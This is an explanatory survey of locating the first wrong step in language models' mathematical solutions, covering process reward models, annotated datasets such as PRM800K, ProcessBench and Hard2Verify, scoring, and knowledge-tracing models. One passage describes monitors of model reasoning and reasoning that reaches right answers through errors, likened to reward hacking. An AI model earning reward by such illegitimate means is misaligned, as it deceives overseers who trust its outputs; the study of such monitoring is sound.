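# Locating the wrong step in a language model's multi-step solution

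## The task: finding the first wrong step

A language model usually writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. Each line builds on the lines above it, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Checking only the answer can reveal that something went wrong, but not where. Error localisation is the task of finding the first wrong step in a written solution to a given problem, or reporting that there is none. A localiser is any method that does this, whether a person or a machine applies it.

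Suppose a shop sells an $80 jacket at 25% off and then adds 8% tax. A model uses four steps to work out what the customer pays.

| Step | The model's solution | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount is $20. | $20 |
| 2 | 80 + 20 = 100, so the reduced price is $100. | $60 |
| 3 | The tax is $8. | $4.80 |
| 4 | The total is $108. | $64.80 |

The model went wrong in step 2, where it added the discount instead of subtracting it. It made no new mistakes after that, since 8% of 100 is 8, and 100 plus 8 is 108.

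### Steps, and the trouble after a mistake

A step is one unit of a written solution that a reader judges as a whole, usually a line, a paragraph or a sentence. Where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked for numbered steps. Solutions collected from many models are harder to divide, because some models break lines so often that a "step" is half a thought, while others pack several inferences into one paragraph. For *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of localisers, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore removed all the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. The division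 affects the result. For example, if steps 1 and 2 of the jacket solution formed a single paragraph, the first wrong step would be step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 are harder to label than step 2. Step 3 follows from what precedes it, since the tax on $100 is $8, but it is false because the tax on this jacket is $4.80. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the choice as one between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the final answer, and research groups have settled it in incompatible ways. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade olympiad solutions and mark any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, so steps 3 and 4 would both fail. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, would label both "propagated errors" because they use the false $100 as a premise, but a later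 step that did not rely on it could still pass. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, does not automatically treat an unchanged later step as wrong when an earlier step contains an error.

All of these rules give the same verdict on steps 1 and 2. This agreement motivates the first-error rule, which most of the field has adopted. Under this rule, the annotator finds the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before it, and does not judge the later ones. Lightman and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) did the same in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, to avoid judging sound deductions from a false premise.

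Another option is to label prefixes. A prefix is the problem together with all steps up to and including a given one, and its label records whether everything so far is correct. In the jacket example, the four prefixes are labeled correct, wrong, wrong, wrong. Once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix is wrong too, so the position of the first error determines all the prefix labels, and vice versa. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, therefore asked annotators only for the first major mistake and derived every other label from it. However, a prefix label may give little information about the prefix's last step. If the jacket solution had a fifth step, "a 25% discount leaves 75% of the price", that step would be true and independent of step 2, but its prefix label would still be "wrong". The term *step label* is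 used for both kinds of label, so readers have to check which kind a dataset contains.

Papers differ on what counts as the first error. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false just because it lacks a proof, and they let a model try an approach and drop it as long as it makes no false claim along the way. Pandit and colleagues fail a step that invokes a theorem without justifying its use. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from a formal proof checker that mark the first *unjustified* step, so its verifier should flag an earlier step in some solutions than the ProcessBench annotators did. By contrast, *Cliff* (2026) instructs its judge to excuse a slip that does not affect later steps. Two localisers can therefore disagree about a solution because they use different definitions, even if neither has misread it.

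People also find this difficult. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step (64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement). The difficulty depends on the subject matter. On mechanical tasks such as sorting words, Tyen and colleagues recorded near-perfect reliability from annotators with no special training.

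### Three questions about one mistake

Someone who asks for "the wrong step" may want to know which step is false, which step lowered the chance of a right answer, or which missing skill caused the failure. These questions can have different answers for the same solution.

Judged by falsity, the wrong step in the jacket problem is step 2. Answering the second question requires the step value, which is the probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, reaches the right answer. Suppose some model gets to $64.80 in 90% of its continuations after step 1, 60% after step 2, 10% after step 3, and none after step 4. The figure after step 2 is still 60% because the model often goes back and corrects a discount that raised the price. The step value falls most at step 3, even though that step contains no new mistake.

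A true step can lead to a wrong answer too. If the solution had opened with "25 − 8 = 17", the arithmetic would be correct, but a model continuing from there may well take 17% off the price and arrive at $66.40. A step can also be false but harmless, as in "the discount is $20, because 25% is one fifth", which gives a false reason for the right number.

The answer to the third question is a skill, which may affect more than one step. The obvious candidate is knowing that a discount is subtracted from the price, but a solver who always adds whatever amount it has just computed would produce the same table. That habit would explain both the mistaken addition at step 2 and the correct one at step 4, where tax is added to the price. A tutor would also give credit for step 3, since the solver took 8% of a price correctly. Knowledge tracing, which estimates a learner's skills from a sequence of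 right and wrong responses, addresses this third question.

The literature mixes the first two questions. Uesato and colleagues define a major mistake as a step that expresses something incorrect *or* one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The first condition concerns falsity and the second recoverability. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of step correctness and proposes one under which any incorrect step entails a wrong final answer. This definition simplifies proofs but does not fit real solutions. Annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of the right-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems that Zheng and colleagues took from the Omni-MATH collection.

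Yeadon and colleagues deliberately recorded the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, because they considered judgements of causal importance less reliable. Falsity is the right default criterion for a localiser because a reader can check it from the written solution alone, whereas a step value depends on which model continues the solution.

### From scores to a location

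Much of the automatic work uses reward models, which are trained to grade another model's output. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score a whole solution by its final answer, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. As a training example, the jacket solution gives an ORM only the fact that 108 is not 64.80, whereas it gives a PRM the facts that step 1 is correct and step 2 is not. Lightman and colleagues note that outcome and process supervision provide the same information about a correct solution, and that both reveal when a solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where the mistake is.

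Researchers use "PRM" both for models trained to estimate the value of a step and for models trained to judge whether it is correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note both uses in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and choose correctness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the term for models that judge the current step and call those that estimate value "value models".

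A PRM scores each step, so finding the first wrong step requires a rule for turning those scores into a location. The simplest rule picks the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose a PRM gives the four jacket steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.50 of being correct. A threshold of 0.5 picks step 3, while a threshold of 0.6 picks step 2. The threshold is therefore part of the localiser, and choosing it requires data with known errors. For PRMs that produce raw scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their grade-school problems and kept it for the harder ones.

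The other rule, which Gadetsky and colleagues write out, computes a probability for every possible verdict. For the first error to be at step *j*, all earlier steps must be correct and step *j* wrong. Writing r₁, r₂, … for the scores:

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

P(no error) = the product of all the scores

| Verdict | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
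| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.45 | 0.428 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.70 | 0.366 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.078 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.078 |

The most probable verdict is that step 2 is the first error, even though its score passed the 0.5 threshold. Step 3 has a lower score, but it can only be the first error if step 2 is correct, and the PRM's score for step 2 is close to 0.5. Lightman and colleagues use the value in the last line of the table to score a whole solution.

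*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if every step fails at the same rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. Step 1 is then the most likely place for it, and each later step is a little less likely than the one before. At a failure rate of 5% per step, a twenty-step solution has only a 36% chance of being free of error. The constant rate is a simplification. Many ProcessBench errors do come early, but in the harder material of Pandit and colleagues, the models tended to make their first error after a few correct steps.

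A language model acting as judge can name the first wrong step directly, without scoring the steps. Pandit and colleagues compared this with asking the judge for a verdict on every step and taking the first one it marks wrong. Judging every step helped the stronger judges most and hurt several weaker ones, so they advise testing both methods for each model.

### Scoring a localiser

The usual score is built from two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the localiser names the exact step; the other is the share of correct solutions that it passes as correct. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum. A localiser with 0.60 on faulty solutions and 0.90 on correct ones gets

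2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 1.08 / 1.50 = 0.72,

slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.75. The gap widens as the two accuracies move apart. A localiser that passes everything has accuracies of 0 and 1, which average to 0.5 and have a harmonic mean of 0. Real models come close to this. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every correct solution and located 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8 on a scale of 100.

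Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues call the localisation version "Balanced F1" to prevent confusion.

A localiser gets credit only if it names the exact step where the first error occurs. One that names step 3 of the jacket solution scores the same as one that finds no fault, although it has detected that something is wrong. The Hard2Verify results show how much this matters, because the same step-by-step verdicts can be scored for detecting that a solution contains an error and for naming the first one. GPT-5's balanced F1 was 89.5 for detection and 75.7 for naming the first error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 85.5 and 62.8. Yeadon and colleagues sort the failures into flags that come too early, flags that come too late and missed errors.

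### Why the location matters

The most direct use of finding the first wrong step is to correct the solution. If step 2 of the jacket example is marked as wrong, a model can keep step 1 and rewrite from there. Tyen and colleagues tried this with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, on five simple reasoning tasks. They gave the model the true location of the error, had it produce a different step at that point, and let it finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. The procedure also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, so it helps only when the model is often wrong to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on one of the tasks, it would lower a model's accuracy from 99% to 92.8%.

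Locating the first wrong step helps in training because it identifies which part of a failed attempt to change. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, supplied by a larger reward model. The models trained on step labels were better at picking out right answers at every dataset size tested. *InT* (2026) uses the location more directly, by having a model find the first critical error that the solution never recovers from and propose replacement steps to learn from. Teaching software also needs to locate errors, and *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites giving students feedback as one reason to study the task.

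Another motive is human oversight of AI systems. OpenAI argued in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, whereas rewarding the outcome may reward a bad process. Yeadon and colleagues are concerned with monitors, models that read another model's reasoning and flag problems. A flawed argument that reaches an acceptable conclusion resembles reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by illegitimate means. Of their 237 physics solutions, 24 reached the correct answer through an error, and a monitor that checked only conclusions would have passed all 24.

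## Solutions labelled by people

A person's label on a step is the most direct evidence of where a solution goes wrong. Researchers use these labels to train PRMs and to test localisers of every kind. How useful the labels are depends on who the annotators were, what they could consult, and which solutions they read.

### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues published the best-known collection, PRM800K, in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the problems come from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. One model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote the solutions.

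Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. According to the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. In the jacket problem, "the price before the discount is $80" would be neutral and "the discount is $20" positive. The body of the paper defines neutral more loosely, to include a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under both definitions, annotators could label an unreasonable step negative even if it was not false, so the first negative step in PRM800K is not always the first false one.

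The annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to steer them towards a particular method. Before the main phase, each annotator took a test of 30 items on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Anyone who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could join, so an annotator could mislabel up to a quarter of the items and still pass. The team later removed annotators whose work got worse.

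In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators compared several candidates for each next step and could write their own step if all the candidates were bad. This was slow, and annotators spent much of their time labelling long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, they received complete solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative.

The team also chose which solutions to show the annotators. A PRM learns little from an obvious mistake, so the annotators mostly saw what Lightman and colleagues call "convincing wrong answers", which are solutions that end in a wrong answer but get a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each one. The second phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds. To estimate the benefit of choosing convincing solutions, they ran a smaller experiment in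 which their best PRM replaced the annotators. In that experiment, labelling convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

This selection cut the share of solutions ending in a right answer from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. PRM800K therefore over-represents mistakes that one PRM rated as plausible in one model's work, and nobody can use it to estimate how often GPT-4 made mistakes or which kinds were typical.

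A PRM trained on these labels reads a solution and predicts the annotator's label after the last token of each step. Lightman and colleagues treat neutral steps as correct. They score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, which slightly penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while twenty give 0.67. Taking the lowest step probability instead would give 0.98 in both cases. The choice made little difference in their tests, where the product reached 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%.

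Those percentages come from a test of choosing between solutions. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the PRM picked the one with the highest score for each problem, and 78.2% of the picks had the right answer. This was a strong result in 2023 but is now dated. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues cited a score above 96% for GPT-5 Pro on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

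A PRM that is good at picking solutions can still miss individual errors, and Lightman and colleagues print several that theirs missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that wrongly counted one favourable outcome per colour, five out of 30, which led to an answer of 1/6. There are ten favourable outcomes, because Bob holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved and can return either one, so the correct answer is 1/3.

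In its second phase, PRM800K has no labels for steps after the first error. In *AutoPRM* (2024), by contrast, annotators compared each solution with a standard one and marked the first significant error. The researchers then derived all the other labels from that error, as Uesato and colleagues had done.

### Solutions that teachers labelled

Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, collected 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems. Teachers, whom they recruited online, marked the exact step of the first error and could look at a reference solution while they did so. A second annotator labelled 10% of the sample, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

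κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on 20% of the solutions by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means that they actually agreed on 80%.

GPT-3.5 wrote the "student" solutions in this dataset. Daheim and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each problem and kept the most common wrong one. They used a model because real pupils' data is sensitive, and they note that pupils may skip steps or write less exact notation. The labels therefore show more about language models' errors than about pupils', and they over-represent errors that GPT-3.5 made repeatedly.

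Giving GPT-3.5 a worked solution to compare with helped it detect errors more than it helped it locate them. Its F1 for judging whether a solution was right or wrong rose from 0.59 to 0.97, while its score for naming the first wrong step rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Comparing final answers is enough to judge whether a solution is right, but not to find the first wrong step.

Locating the error affected what a tutor said next. In a separate evaluation, teachers judged that 82.1% of Llama 3 70B's replies pointed out the root cause of the mistake when the model had first described the error correctly, compared with 41.7% when it had not. The evaluation covered only 40 conversations, and the teachers agreed poorly about which replies pointed out the root cause (kappa 0.21).

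### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test localisers on harder problems and more varied solutions. PRM800K was of little use for this because most of its solutions stop at the first error, so a localiser could just name the last step. Only 90 complete solutions in its test set were suitable. Of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, 400 answer problems from GSM8K, a grade-school collection, and 1,000 each answer problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers for each collection.

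One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets −28°. The rule is false because those two cosines have opposite signs. The annotators marked this step as the first error.

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination, but they hesitated over solutions to competition problems they were unsure how to solve themselves. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step. Lightman and colleagues had withheld references because they feared biasing annotators towards one method. On olympiad problems, the greater danger seems to be that an annotator without a reference misses the error.

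Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total. It also removed a few solutions that had wrong final answers but in which the annotators found no error.

| Problem source | Right answers with a wrong step | First three annotators agree (faulty solutions) | First three annotators agree (correct solutions) |
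|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is much lower on faulty solutions, where annotators have many steps to choose from. The percentages also overstate agreement, because they cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Across all four sources, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these solutions. If the discarded solutions count as disagreements, that falls to about 46%. So a ProcessBench label is fairly trustworthy for its solution, but the benchmark leaves out many solutions on which experts could not agree on where the error was. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the set against the hardest problems.

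The first column of percentages shows how often a solution with a right answer contains a wrong step. The share rises steeply with difficulty, and no single model was responsible for it. These figures depend on what the annotators counted as an error. Zheng and colleagues included missing conditions and missing justifications as well as false calculations and invalid deductions, and they did not ask annotators to record the type. Some of the 51.8% on Omni-MATH may therefore be solutions in which every statement is true but the argument has gaps.

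### How general models score

Zheng and colleagues tested models on ProcessBench in 2024. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had 71.5. The PRMs all scored lower. The best, which Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, had 56.5. The PRMs available from other groups, some of them trained on synthetic labels, scored between 26.6 and 42.1.

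The agreement figures allow a rough comparison between o1-mini and a single expert. Three matching votes settle a case and determine its final label. On faulty Omni-MATH solutions, annotators cast 3.79 votes per case on average, so 79% of the votes matched the final label. The second column below gives the same percentage for the other sources, and the other columns show how often each model named the labelled step.

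| Faulty solutions from | Single annotation matches final label (calculated) | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 70.0% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 84% | 54.4% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 81% | 45.8% | 80.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 79% | 45.2% | 74.8% |

By this measure, o1-mini was about as close to the consensus as an individual annotator with a reference solution, even though the comparison favours the annotators, whose own votes decided the label. ProcessBench can therefore probably do little to distinguish between stronger models, because some of the remaining disagreement will come from doubtful labels.

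*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares PRMs on ProcessBench and finds that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 2025 model, is the strongest overall because of additional large-scale process supervision. The comparison covers small specialised models, so it doesn't show how well frontier systems perform.

Zhang, Fu and Jin tested GPT-5 on all the GSM8K solutions and 400 of the MATH ones in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026). They report F1 scores of 9.2 and 13.6, whereas Zheng and colleagues had measured 79.2 and 63.6 for the older GPT-4o. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 named the right step in fewer than 8% of the faulty solutions.

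The numbering of the steps probably explains part of this. ProcessBench counts from 0, so the label 2 refers to the third step. In one example that Zhang, Fu and Jin print, the human label is 2, for a false claim about the signs of sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 objected to the same claim but called it step 3, and the scoring treated this as a failure. If the models often counted from 1, the scores mostly measure a mismatch in numbering and should not count as evidence that GPT-5 is worse at this task than GPT-4o.

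### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test localisers on work by the strongest models of 2025. They took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After removing badly formatted solutions, they kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Open-ended problems, such as proofs, make up 78.5% of the set, compared with about 10% of ProcessBench. A localiser cannot rely on checking the final answer for these problems.

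Most of the annotators had an advanced degree in mathematics, and all of them had the official solutions. Each annotation went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. The annotators judged 58% of the steps correct. Few solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than half of its steps right but completed only 4 of its 72 solutions without an error.

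Models that did respectably on ProcessBench did badly here. The table compares their F1 scores for naming the first error.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker judge models failed by approving almost everything. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step, followed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at 60.6. These figures date from October 2025, and later models may well do better.

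The drop may come partly from a stricter standard as well as harder mathematics, since Hard2Verify also fails true steps that lack sufficient justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general claim about polynomials after proving it for a single input. The annotators rejected the step because two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it and did not mention the generalisation. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B again raised no objection. A localiser that looks only for false statements would pass many steps like these. Measuring how much of the drop comes from the stricter standard would require labelling the same solutions under both standards.

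A localiser's score also depends partly on which model wrote the solutions in the test. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

Extra reasoning within a single attempt helped. Moving gpt-oss-120B from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its balanced F1 for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues also took the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but this barely improved on a single quick verdict.

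### Giving the localiser a reference solution

Annotators found reference solutions useful. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar tested whether they also help models, using six models on the teacher-labelled solutions and on 2,077 solutions from PRM800K. Each model tried to name the first wrong step under three conditions: with only the problem and the faulty solution, with the reference solution added, and with a corrected version of the faulty solution in place of the reference. The model made the corrected version by using the reference to rewrite the faulty solution with as few changes as possible.

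The jacket problem shows why a corrected version might help. A reference solution could be the single line 80 × 0.75 × 1.08 = 64.80, which gives the right answer but has no parts that line up with the four steps of the faulty solution. A corrected version would give the discount as $20, the reduced price as $60, the tax as $4.80 and the total as $64.80. It first differs from the faulty solution at step 2, where the error is.

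The table gives the percentage of solutions in which a model named the exact step.

| Model | Teacher-labelled: alone | With reference | With correction | PRM800K: alone | With reference | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
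| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random step | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

References clearly helped most models, and corrected versions usually helped a little more, but even then the models missed at least a third of the errors in the grade-school problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, did worse with a correction on both datasets. Its corrected versions often kept the original mistake and added more false steps to reach the reference answer.

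When models misplaced the error, the direction of the miss varied with the type of mistake. If the writer had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step well after the true error. If the writer had left out a quantity or added an extra one, models tended to name a step slightly too early. Models showed neither tendency for plain calculation mistakes.

Every solution in the experiment was wrong, so no model had to decide whether there was an error, and these accuracies are not comparable with F1 scores on ProcessBench. The models were also from 2024 or earlier. A reference helped GPT-4o, but it might not help a model strong enough to solve these problems reliably.

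### Solving a problem and assessing a solution

A model that can solve a problem has, in effect, its own reference solution, which might help it locate errors in other solutions. Zhang, Fu and Jin report that GPT-5's assessments of MATH solutions were right 70.5% of the time on problems it had solved and 24.6% on problems it had not. The gaps for GPT-4 and for GSM8K were similar.

Their comparison has a serious problem because it does not separate faulty solutions from correct ones. In their data, GPT-5 recognised 87.4% of the correct MATH solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the faulty ones. Easy problems are more likely to come with correct solutions, and GPT-5 is also more likely to solve them. Suppose 79% of the solutions were correct for problems it solved, and 21% for problems it did not. Then its accuracy would be about 71% in the first group and 24% in the second, almost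 exactly what they found, even if solving a problem did not help it assess a solution. A fair test would compare solved and unsolved problems among faulty solutions only. There is also some doubt about which problems GPT-5 solved, since a score of 30.5% on MATH is implausibly low for that model.

Srivatsa and colleagues used only faulty solutions, which avoids the difficulty. They found that solving a problem was only weakly correlated with locating the error in a solution to it, with correlations below 0.2 across models and conditions. They also trained a classifier to predict when a model would find the right step. Whether the model had solved the problem contributed 1.1% of the classifier's predictive weight, compared with 17.9% for how closely the reference or corrected solution matched the faulty one up to the error. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on problems about the forces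 in trusses and also found that the best solvers were not necessarily the most reliable judges of students' work.

Solving ability still seems to matter when comparing whole models on very hard problems. On Hard2Verify, judges that were better at solving difficult problems generally ranked higher, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some baseline of solving ability may be necessary. This is compatible with the weak correlation on easier problems, because a model needs to be able to follow an olympiad proof to find the error in it, but being able to solve a grade-school problem does not ensure that it will check someone else's solution carefully.

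Pandit and colleagues also argue that verifying is easier than solving. They had each of the three frontier models check its own solutions, and the share of steps it judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can match its solving score without finding any errors. If 58% of the steps in a solution are correct and the model approves every step, it has judged 58% of them correctly. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

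### Problems that annotators cannot check

In every collection described here, annotators had access to the final answer or a full solution. The PRM800K annotators knew the final answer, and the teachers and the experts behind ProcessBench and Hard2Verify could consult full solutions, so the labels cover only problems that somebody had already solved. Annotators would have no such reference for an open research problem. Zheng and colleagues observed hesitation among doctoral-level mathematicians, which suggests that labels for such a problem would be slower to produce and less consistent. Strong scores on these benchmarks are only indirect evidence that a localiser would work on open problems.

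The time labelling takes also limits how many solutions people can label. At Hard2Verify's rate of two and a half hours per solution, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take about 187,500 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person.

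## Skill models fitted to students' steps

Tutoring software produced step labels long before language models did. When a student enters a solution line by line, the software marks each line right or wrong, and knowledge tracing uses the marks to estimate skills that nobody can observe directly. The estimate describes the student, for example "this student probably cannot convert units". It can be used to locate a wrong step only if someone has already recorded which skills each step requires.

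### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson introduced the classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), in 1994. It follows one skill at a time and assumes that a student either has mastered it or has not. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, describe BKT as a hidden Markov model, which means that an unobserved state changes from step to step and affects the responses that the software records. Four probabilities define the model:

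- The prior, L₀, is the chance that the student has mastered the skill before any practice.
- The learning probability, T, is the chance that a student without the skill acquires it at a practice opportunity.
- The slip, S, is the chance of a wrong response despite mastery.
- The guess, G, is the chance of a right response without mastery.

In the original model, students never forget a skill. A common variant adds a probability of forgetting.

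The model updates its estimate after every step. If p is the current probability of mastery, Bayes' rule gives

p after a wrong step = p × S / [p × S + (1 − p) × (1 − G)]

p after a right step = p × (1 − S) / [p × (1 − S) + (1 − p) × G]

In the first formula, the numerator is the probability that the student has the skill and slips. The denominator adds the probability that the student lacks the skill and fails to guess. With mastery at 0.60, a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20, a wrong step gives

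0.60 × 0.10 / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.158.

A right step would have raised the estimate to 0.871. The model then allows for learning from the attempt:

p at the next step = p + (1 − p) × T

If T is 0.10, the estimate rises from 0.158 to 0.242. One right step then raises it to 0.631, and a second to 0.896. With a slip of 0.30 instead of 0.10, the same wrong step would have lowered the estimate only to 0.36, rather than 0.158, because an error is weaker evidence that a student lacks the skill if that student often slips.

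BKT needs each step judged separately from earlier mistakes, but many of the datasets built for language models do not label steps this way. In the jacket problem, steps 1 and 3 both require taking a percentage of a price. The solver did this correctly both times, although step 3 started from the wrong price. Marking both steps right raises the estimated mastery of percentages from 0.60 to 0.97, ignoring any learning between steps. Prefix labels would mark step 3 wrong because of the earlier mistake, and the estimate would fall to 0.46. Labels that stop at the first error would provide no evidence from step 3.

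### Steps that need several skills

BKT also assumes that each step exercises a single skill. When steps need more, researchers write down the requirements in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item or step and a column for each skill. A possible Q-matrix for the jacket problem is:

| Step | Taking a percentage | Adding and subtracting (A) | Knowing which of the two to do (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
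| 1. Find the discount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Find the reduced price | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Find the tax | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Find the total | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Step 2 needs both skills A and B, so a mark of "wrong" does not show which one failed. This is the assignment of blame problem. A person who reads "80 + 20 = 100" can see that the addition is correct but the choice of operation is wrong, while a model that receives only right and wrong marks has to infer which skill failed.

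The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy *and* gate") is a standard way to do so. It assumes that a step requires all of its listed skills, so being strong in one cannot make up for lacking another:

P(right) = 1 − s for a student with every required skill, and g for any other student

Here s and g are the slip and guess for that step. Suppose the student has mastered A with probability 0.9 and, independently, B with probability 0.5. As before, s is 0.10 and g is 0.20. After a wrong response, the four combinations of skills compare as follows.

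| Student has | Probability before | Chance of an error | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| A only | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.742 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.082 |

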